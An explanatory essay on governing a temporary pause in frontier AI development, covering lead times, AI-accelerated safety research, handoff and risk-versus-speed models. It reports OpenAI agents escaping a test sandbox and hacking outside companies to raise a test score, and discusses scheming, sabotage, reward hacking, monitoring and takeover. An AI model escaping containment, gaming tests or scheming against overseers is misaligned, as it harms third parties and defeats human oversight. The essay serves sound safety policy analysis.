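# Governing a temporary pause in frontier AI development

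## What a temporary pause is and what it is meant to buy

A temporary pause in frontier AI development is a halt to, or a strong limit on, raising the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems, which its backers expect to lift after some months or years. AI companies are making their systems more powerful faster than researchers are learning to make them safe, and a pause is meant to give safety research time to catch up. In 2026, unlike a few years ago, AI systems do a growing share of the research themselves, so a one-year pause could allow much more than a year's worth of safety work, provided that people can trust the AIs doing it.

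A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but no longer is. The term includes unreleased models, which matters because companies usually use a new model internally before they sell it.

The main danger a pause addresses is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI disclosed a case in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company's AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a more capable swarm of agents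 with the same degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

### From a six-month pause to tools for pacing

The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It did not call for a halt to AI development in general. Labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit.

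The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures, but no developer paused. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* reports that the companies kept accelerating and invested vast sums in infrastructure. That page is an aggregator and weak evidence on its own, but the series of models that have since overtaken GPT-4 is enough to show that development continued.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the relevant failures, and he believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fairly convincing argument about alignment research, but it doesn't refute the rest of the 2023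 proposal. Auditing schemes, oversight of large computing clusters and new regulators did not depend on having more capable models to study, and three years later AI company employees were still asking for such tools.

They did so on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of leading AI companies (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator TheZvi, reprints the full text and roughly estimates from LinkedIn staff numbers that 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's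 signed.

The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. But they asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing "automated AI development", so that the option exists if needed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would hold, someone would close it at once. TheZvi granted much of this but defended the vagueness as necessary to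 get so many senior people to sign.

Six weeks later Pachocki went further under his own name. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Bans, slower progress and late releases

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, shows how a temporary pause differs from a permanent ban, because it contains both. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would only pause advanced AI short of superintelligence, until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models.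 The pause has no fixed end date, but a government can work to meet the conditions for ending it.

Some proposals fall between a temporary pause and a permanent ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Such a prohibition could in principle end, but nobody can say when or whether it would, so for planning purposes it is closer to a ban.

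A pause is the extreme case of pacing. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when developers, in one country or across the world, build AIs that exceed a chosen level of capability. In the group's example, the government slows capability research by requiring AI companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers. If the requirement rises to 100%, the companies have no computing power left to train a new frontier model, so the same rule amounts to a pause.

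Executives tend to talk about slowing down and avoid talking about pausing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies must slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in the same essay, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports, he wants the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. So he rejects a general pause but accepts pauses on particular models. Critics consider even that far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. The comparison is persuasive if the driver can learn nothing about where the edge is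 while still moving. In arguing for pacing, Amodei assumes that tests and monitoring will give warning in time.

Delaying a product release is a much weaker measure than any of these, and press reports easily blur the difference. When Anthropic announced a slowdown on 30 November 2026, Lisa Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, described a delay of at least six weeks to training. Delaying a model's training also delays its release, but a company that delays only the release can keep training and use the unreleased model to help build its successor.

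### What exactly stops

"Development" covers several activities, and a company or a regulator can stop one of them and leave the others running.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long initial run in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a large language model. Smaller-scale research continued inside the company during the pause, and Amodei acknowledged that this work would make up for part of the delay.

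Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Much of a model's skill at long, practical tasks can come from this stage, so a company could keep improving its existing models under a pause that covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning also raises a particular safety concern, because a model trained to get high scores may learn to get them in ways nobody wanted.

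Internal use is the activity most closely tied to the fear of runaway progress, because a model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer speeds up work on the next model even if it is never released. Rules can therefore restrict internal use while allowing public release. One option from the AI Futures Project would let companies sell a new model immediately but forbid them to use it for AI research until some months after its training ended. The public would then get to know each model before it helped to build the next.

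Amodei's November proposals also distinguish between training, internal use and release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposals would let regulators block any of these if it posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, instead of waiting until launch.

Even a strict halt on training would not stop all progress in AI. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data in advance and store it, and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

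### Why the window closes

Most people who propose a pause assume it will not last, and the reason they give most often is competition. Lead time is how long a developer or country can pause before a rival catches up, so a company four months ahead of its nearest competitor can pause for about four months.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in raw capabilities. It thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of Chinese progress comes from copying American models and using methods that American researchers discovered, and a halt would cut off the supply of both. Amodei gives similar figures in the WPXI report, saying that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These figures are informed judgements,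 not measurements, and Amodei was using his to show that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. If they are roughly right, a company that stops alone has months before competitors catch up, and a country whose companies stop together has perhaps a year. Only an agreement that includes China could extend that time to several years or, in the AI Futures Project's view, possibly decades.

Political support is less predictable than the behaviour of rivals. In September 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the Sanders–Casar bill little chance of passing, with Republicans controlling Congress and President Trump resisting calls for more oversight. By 1 December, according to The Business Times, sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public worry had made safety legislation more likely. TechRadar's *Bernie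 Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January. Support that shifts this much in ten weeks can shift back, and the AI Futures Project assumes that domestic rules will last only a limited time.

A pause on new capabilities would leave existing models available to doctors and scientists, but it would delay the further benefits of better ones. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. Amodei sells AI, and his forecast may well be too hopeful. But if it is even partly true, each year of delay would mean deaths that better models could have helped prevent. The harm from delay would grow with the length of the pause, as would the pressure to end it.

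### How to use the time

Even if the managers of a pause have little control over its length, they may be able to influence how much research gets done during it. The speed multiplier is how many times faster research goes with AI labour than with human researchers alone. In the simplest case, the amount of research done in a pause is its length times the multiplier, so one year at a multiplier of 3 produces as much as three years without AI help. The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI itself. This figure is related to the speed multiplier but does not measure the same thing. It also concerns capabilities, and safety research may not speed up at the same rate.

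The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa built a strategy on this idea in a short 2025 note. He would give the safety research to the most capable AIs that people can still trust, even if that means leaving the newest generation switched off or building a new one for safety work alone. The managers of the pause would monitor the AIs closely and apply the results step by step, so that they could run stronger AIs without sabotage and get the research done faster. They would also have to guard every advance in capabilities against theft, because a rival who stole one could race ahead and force the pause to end early. AIs that do the research faster also bring more risk, and Kwa offers guesses at how much. He thinks handling this trade-off well matters more than adding years, and he would take one well-run year over three run by the average head of an AI lab. The plan depends on whether research by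 AIs that people already trust can justify trusting the next ones before the lead time runs out.

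## How much safety research AI systems can do

Safety researchers choose a question, run experiments, check the results, and apply them to the systems companies build. AI speeds up these steps by very different amounts. An AI system can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether the experiment is worth running and whether to believe the result. The slow steps limit what a pause can achieve.

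### Where the work gets stuck

Sceptics of automated safety research worry most about the choice of research questions. AIs can produce more ideas than a team can test, and a poor choice could waste much of the pause. For instance, a team might spend a year fixing the failures of today's models one by one, only to find that the fixes don't work on the next generation. Human researchers can make some of these choices early by writing detailed proposals for AIs to carry out.

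AI helps most with running experiments, because much of that work is programming. Computing power and waiting time limit how much it can help. A thousand AI systems doing research on one shared cluster of chips still have to queue for it, and testing how a model behaves on very long tasks means waiting while it works through some. A pause could ease the shortage of computing power, since chips that would have trained the next frontier model might become available for safety experiments.

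Checking results is harder to speed up, because AIs make mistakes that look convincing and a misaligned one might sabotage the work. A commenter on the essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* writes that language models help him only with questions he can almost answer already, because only then can he quickly recognise a wrong answer. In places, humans are already checking less. Kwa (2026) estimated how much coding agents speed up Anthropic's researchers, and noted that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second human had.

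Applying a research finding can take as long as making it. A training method that makes a small test model more honest may fail on a frontier model, so engineers have to build it into the real training process and test again. A strict halt on training can block this step, because it requires training a model with the new method. Without any pause, the problem is lack of time. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that as AI speeds up the development of each new generation, developers have less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

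The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a research project can go. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 19, with 9 for the faster part and 10 for the rest, making it about 5.3 times faster overall. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days.

At that point, shortening the human part of the work helps slightly more than speeding up the AI. Doubling the AI's speed again would cut the project to 14.5 days, while halving the time the human part takes would cut it to 14. If AI could speed up only half of the work tenfold, the project would take 55 days and the multiplier would be just 1.8. A one-year pause might therefore produce five years' worth of safety research or less than two, depending on how much of the work AI can do.

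### Adding to human work or multiplying it

The calculation treats the human part as a fixed amount of work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways human and AI effort might combine.

In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research. Humans do some of it and AIs do more. In the multiplicative model, humans become research managers who direct and judge the work of AIs, and total output depends on human understanding multiplied by AI labour.

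Suppose humans contribute 10 units of research a year and AIs bring the total to 100. In the additive model, doubling human effort raises the total to 110. In the multiplicative model, it raises the total to 200 because better direction makes every AI researcher more useful.

Whether the additive or the multiplicative model is right affects what people should do before a pause. If the additive model is right, today's human research hardly matters, and safety researchers might do more good by campaigning for a pause or working out how to use AI labour safely. If the multiplicative model is right, the expertise they build now will count many times over later. The essay uses a factor of ten as an illustration.

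One reply to the essay doubts that human supervision will stay the bottleneck for long. Its author expects progress to be limited more by people not daring to run stronger AIs without better ways to monitor and control them. He would therefore work on oversight methods, which help with every research problem at once. The essay's author answers that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe from a given model, so nobody can tell how much a new oversight method raises the acceptable strength of a model. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since a safety team can judge that one plan worries it more than another without putting a number on either. But he is right that a speed-up from stronger AIs depends on judgements of risk that are still very rough.

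The additive model roughly fits running many separate experiments, while the multiplicative model seems to fit choosing questions and checking answers for as long as people do them. The multiplicative model seems to describe 2026 better, because companies still use AI mainly to assist human researchers. If it is right, safety research during a pause could run short of good supervisors long before it runs short of AI labour.

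### How much AI speeds up Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on AI-assisted research is a METR study that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and covered data on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

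METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a doubling is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

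METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI. On a simple reading, the rate would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one without the extra help from AI, so the extra help multiplied progress by about 1.7. That figure is relative to a period when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI.

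The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's own staff disagreed to some extent, and outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable, but the public has to take much of the conclusion on trust.

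Anthropic's own earlier estimates were lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's August risk report said AI made research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2", though a private version stated this less confidently. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, reported no sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (TheZvi) gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put the figure at 1.7, and METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

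These results are mostly consistent. The estimate rose as newer models entered the data, as it would if progress were accelerating. But the case for a full doubling therefore depends heavily on a few internal models that the public has never used.

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as "dramatic acceleration" and ties stronger security and internal monitoring to it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed that line. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers judged it plausible that even the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

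In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani explain that the speed-up may hold only for well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. It may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. This is the most important caveat for safety research, because many of the field's important questions are messy.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher and much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Both numbers could be true, by the earlier arithmetic. If AI made 55% of the company's work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company's work overall would go only about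 twice as fast.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa cautions that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He infers from standard economic models that each researcher's output has more than doubled, if the code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

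Self-reported gains are smaller outside Anthropic. METR's *Featured Research* page summarises a survey in which 349 technical workers estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt numbers that high. It also ran trials, because people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, while newer ones speed them up, but METR no longer considers its trial method reliable.

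### Giving AI agents a whole project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents could replace a human research team, which is harder than speeding one up. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both resulting papers. A repeat on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

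Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may be hard on work that competes with their own. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the four steps of research. The agents managed the programming but did not produce a paper that experts in the subject would accept.

METR came to a similar view of work inside Anthropic. It concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

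Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers is closer to the work a pause would need, because it concerns safety. The study covered ten target failures and also involved 28 human researchers. Anthropic draws no direct comparison between the AIs and the people, so the study does not support a speed multiplier for safety research. Any such multiplier is a guess until someone runs a fair comparison, in which both groups work on the same problem with similar time and computing power and face the same checks at the end.

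### Which fields AI will speed up first

Safety research could speed up with AI's help and still fall behind if capability research speeds up more or sooner. One forecaster tried to predict which fields AI will make ten times faster first. He expects most capability research to reach that point before most safety research.

He scored five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI should speed up more easily. The factors were:

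- the length of the tasks
- how far the work is routine engineering rather than new insight
- how much data exists to train on
- how easily researchers can check results
- how little the work depends on computing power
- how little a scheming AI could spoil it
- how strongly companies want to automate it

He read a sample of papers and AI-written summaries for each area and gave his own scores. Then he asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for theirs and averaged the two sets, giving his own more weight. The overall score is a weighted average of the seven factors.

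| Area | Type | Ease of checking results | Freedom from computing limits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools) | Capability | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capability | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Data generation | Capability | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training methods | Capability | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
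| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI could do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Better pretraining algorithms | Capability | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AIs whose work people can't fully check) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Capability areas score higher on average (6.4) than safety areas (5.2). The exception is better pretraining algorithms, which scores below three of the safety areas because testing new algorithms takes so much computing power.

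The numbers are less precise than they look. The forecaster spent about a week on them, says his uncertainty is high and warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. The AI ratings aren't much of an independent check, since language models have probably read many of the same arguments he has. He also grants that a large advance might speed up all the areas almost at once, and then the order would hardly matter.

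His forecast depends mostly on the claim that safety results are hard to check, which is plausible, and much less on the claim that companies care more about capabilities. Removing ease of checking from the average of his scores shrinks the gap between capability and safety from 1.2 points to less than 0.1, while removing the companies' incentives leaves a gap of about 1.0.

One critic argued that the forecast gives too little weight to task length. Once AIs can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether a change has made them more capable will itself take a long time, which slows capability research. Many safety experiments can use much shorter tasks. The argument seems right for general improvements in ability, but it doesn't apply to making models cheaper to train or run, because there researchers hold ability constant and measure the cost.

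The forecast describes what happens if nobody intervenes, but the managers of a pause could change the order by assigning AI labour and computing power to safety. The forecaster suggests a milder version, in which a company uses each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Such rules can make up for weak incentives, but alignment theory would still be just as hard to check.

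### The questions that are hardest to check

The main objection to automating safety research is that AI may speed up everything except the work that matters most. A central question about any capable AI is whether it behaves well because it shares its developers' aims or because it is waiting until it has enough power to act on its own. Nobody can safely test this by giving it that power and watching what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, and people disagree about how to interpret it.

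If the objection is right, the figure of 5.3 in the earlier example is misleading. The 10% of work that AI can't speed up might contain the one question the rest depends on, and five years of progress on everything else wouldn't answer it. AIs might fix thousands of particular failures in ways that all stop working on a much more capable system.

Optimists first argue that AIs can speed up theoretical work because they can think much faster than a person. Hiring more theorists helps little, since the work is hard to split among many people. One safety researcher guesses that AIs of about human ability could make theory go 5 to 10 times faster. Sceptics reply that people still have to understand the results before they can choose the next step, and that nobody can absorb a month of new theory in a day.

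Another reply is that future researchers will be able to study the AIs they are worried about, whereas much of today's work uses weaker stand-ins. Amodei makes a similar point when he says that a pause is more useful now than in 2023. But this argument applies only to models that already exist. A company can't study a dangerous model before training it, and the training may be part of the danger.

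Researchers can also make some of the hard questions easier to check. They can train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether a new method finds it, or set one team of AIs to attempt sabotage while another tries to catch it. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know the right answer and can score thousands of attempts automatically. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself in training. The work is still well suited to AI labour, and people could start much of it before a pause begins.

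Finally, researchers may not need to know how to align a system far cleverer than themselves. If they can build AIs of roughly human ability that they have good reason to trust, those AIs could then work on that problem. Sceptics suspect that making even these AIs trustworthy requires the same basic understanding. They may be right, but people can test an AI of about their own ability much more thoroughly than a superhuman one. This is the most promising of the replies, and it relies on handing work over to AIs at some stage.

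### Handoff

Handoff is the point when humans let AI systems direct safety research without checking most of it. AIs may do nearly all the labour before then, as long as people still choose the questions, read the important results and decide what to apply. After handoff, the AIs make most of these decisions too.

Handoff becomes more attractive as AIs get faster. In the 100-day example, AI works at ten times human speed and the project takes 19 days. If AIs also did the human part at that speed, the project would take 10 days, which is slightly less than double the pace. With AIs a hundred times faster than people, the project would take 10.9 days, 10 of them for the human part. Handing over that part would cut the project to one day, which a developer who fears that a rival is catching up would find hard to refuse.

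When people hand safety research over to AIs, they give up most of their chances to notice a mistake. Before the handoff, restrictions on what AIs can do and human checks on important results offer some protection even if the AIs aren't fully trustworthy. These measures offer much less protection once the AIs decide which questions to study and how to combine the findings. AIs can check each other, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, and later research would build on them.

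People can hand safety research over to AI systems gradually. It makes sense to start with tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as generating large numbers of simulated attacks for testing monitoring systems, since even mediocre examples are useful there. The last results people should stop checking are the ones they use to decide whether an AI is trustworthy, because an error in those would undermine everything they hand over afterwards.

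By October 2026, Anthropic had not reached handoff in its research as a whole. Its staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance and fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part. But METR saw signs that those contributions would soon become more important.

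## How capable the AI researchers should be

While people still direct the safety research, they choose which AI systems do it. A more capable AI does the work faster, but if it is misaligned, it could do more damage and its misalignment would be harder to notice. The managers of a pause therefore have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for speed.

The essay *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" of capability, where AI can radically improve safety work but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Its author isn't sure people will be able to use it, and especially doubts that it would last long. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is more hopeful. Its author used to think that only AIs with a very high risk of takeover could make safety research ten times faster, but dropped that view after noticing how much thought researchers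 waste on chores when they test their ideas. Moderately capable agents could do those chores.

The managers may have to make do with such agents anyway. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* points out that if people build models much stronger than today's, they may not be confident that the models are trustworthy.

### Kwa's guesses

In his 2025 note on finite pauses, Thomas Kwa imagined three AI systems that the managers might choose between.

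| AI system | Speed of safety research | Existential risk per year | Existential risk per unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 10 times human pace | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Agent-3 | 20 times human pace | 1% | 0.05% |
| Agent-4 | 40 times human pace | 5% | 0.125% |

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. A unit of research is one year's work at human pace, so Agent-2 does 10 units a year. The last column is the yearly risk divided by the speed.

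The speeds and yearly risks are Kwa's guesses and aren't based on measurements. He offered them to illustrate how things might look if the world turned out to need a pause.

The names match those of the AIs in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025. In that story, Agent-2 triples the speed of its developer's algorithmic progress. Agent-3 speeds it up fourfold at first and tenfold a few months later, and Agent-4 speeds it up about fiftyfold. These multipliers are for capability research, so they can't confirm Kwa's figures for safety research.

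The scenario is more useful for showing how the danger might change. Its Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 does what looks good to its developers, which isn't always what is good, and Agent-4 schemes against them. A model like Agent-4 would probably carry a risk of more than 5% a year without excellent safeguards.

Kwa's speeds may be too high. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagined one year with AIs that speed up research threefold and another with AIs that speed it up tenfold. He thought delays and precautions might cancel half the benefit, leaving about six extra years' worth of research. He called even this "quite optimistic", though it is less research than Agent-2 would do in one year.

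In Kwa's figures, risk grows faster than speed, which matters most for the choice of model. Each step up in capability doubles the speed of research and multiplies the yearly risk by five, so the risk per unit of research rises two and a half times. The weakest model is therefore the safest way to do any given amount of research, and only a shortage of time can justify a stronger one. If risk only doubled when speed did, every model would carry the same risk per unit of research, and the managers might as well use the fastest.

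### Getting 30 units of research done

Suppose the managers need 30 units of research. How much risk they run depends on how long they have.

| Length of the pause | Models used | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Agent-2 throughout | 0.6% |
| 2 years | Agent-2 for a year, Agent-3 for a year | 1.2% |
| 18 months | Agent-3 throughout | 1.5% |
| 1 year | Agent-3 for six months, Agent-4 for six months | 3% |
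| 9 months | Agent-4 throughout | 3.75% |

If the pause lasts one year, the managers need an average speed of 30. Six months on Agent-3 produce 10 units at a risk of 0.5%, and six months on Agent-4 produce 20 units at a risk of 2.5%. The total risk is 3%, five times the risk of doing the same research over three years. Four months on Agent-2 and eight on Agent-4 would also produce 30 units, but at a total risk of 3.4%.

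Faster research at no extra risk would make up for the lost time. Kwa sees great value in such advances, and safer model designs might provide some of them. If every speed doubled and the risks stayed the same, the managers could split one year between Agent-2 and Agent-3. They would again get 10 units from the first six months and 20 from the last six, but at a risk of only 0.6%, as in the three-year pause.

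Waiting can be dangerous too, for instance if a careless rival might catch up. Agent-3 finishes the 30 units 18 months sooner than Agent-2 and adds 0.9 percentage points of risk, so it is the better choice if waiting adds more than 0.6 points a year. Agent-4 saves another nine months and adds another 2.25 points, so it is worth using only if waiting adds more than 3 points a year.

### When a stronger model is worth the risk

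In practice, the managers are more likely to face a fixed deadline than a fixed amount of research. In that case, a faster model gets more research done before the pause ends, which should lower the risk that remains afterwards. The managers want to minimise the total risk during and after the pause.

A year on Agent-3 produces 10 more units of research than a year on Agent-2 and adds 0.8 percentage points of risk. Switching to Agent-3 therefore reduces total risk if each unit of research lowers later risk by more than 0.08 points. Moving from Agent-3 to Agent-4 adds 20 units of research and 4 points of risk, so it reduces total risk if each unit lowers later risk by more than 0.2 points.

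The next table shows how far one year of research would lower total risk, in percentage points. A negative number means the year would raise the risk.

| Fall in later risk from each unit | A year on Agent-2 | A year on Agent-3 | A year on Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 0.3 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.1 points | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.3 points | 2.8 | 5 | 7 |

Using Agent-3 for a month should be compared with using Agent-2, which could do half the work in that month at a fifth of the risk. Comparing the benefit of a unit of work only with Agent-3's average risk of 0.05 points per unit would leave out this alternative. If each unit lowered later risk by 0.06 points, Agent-3 would reduce risk overall, but Agent-2 would reduce it by twice as much.

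Nobody has measured how much a unit of research lowers later risk. One safety researcher guesses that huge amounts of fairly routine machine learning research, done very well at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. If this took 225 units, each would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points on average, enough to break even on Agent-4. If it took more than about 560, the average would fall below 0.08 points, and Agent-2 would be the better choice.

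The first units would probably be worth more than the average, because researchers would start with the easiest improvements. That favours using a stronger model in a short pause. A manager who believed the guess of a 50% chance of takeover would be tempted to use Agent-4 immediately, unless the law set a lower limit on risk. But anyone who thinks a takeover is that likely should also doubt that Agent-4 carries a risk of only 5% a year.

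A better reason for stopping short of the strongest model is that people can absorb new research only so fast. If their limit were 25 units a year, Agent-4 would provide only 5 more usable units than Agent-3 while adding 4 points of risk, so each of those units would have to lower later risk by 0.8 points to offset the increase. If their limit were 20 units, Agent-4 would add risk but no usable research.

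The plan in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of two researchers' very rough draft, relies on limiting how capable the AIs become. The draft assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. By default, the company would stop raising general capabilities once its AIs were aligned, could automate AI research and ongoing safety work, and had some further improvements for that work. The researchers expect human understanding to be the bottleneck at that level, so smarter AIs would have to wait for people to catch up. They would raise capabilities further if control of stronger AIs worked well and a lack of AI ability was holding back the research.

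The draft calls for much more capable AIs than a manager with plenty of time would choose based on Kwa's figures. With a lead of a year or less, though, his figures also favour a more capable model. The draft acknowledges that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan.

### Why weaker models should go first

In the one-year example, the managers use Agent-3 for six months and Agent-4 for six months. Under Kwa's plan, they apply safety research as it arrives, which should lower the risk of the models they run next. This would make it safer to begin with Agent-3, the weaker model. The order wouldn't matter if the risks never changed.

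Suppose that every 10 units of research cut the yearly risk of whichever model runs next by a fifth. If Agent-3 runs first, its six months carry the usual risk of 0.5%. The 10 units of research it produces lower Agent-4's yearly risk from 5% to 4%, so Agent-4's six months carry a risk of 2%. The total is 2.5%.

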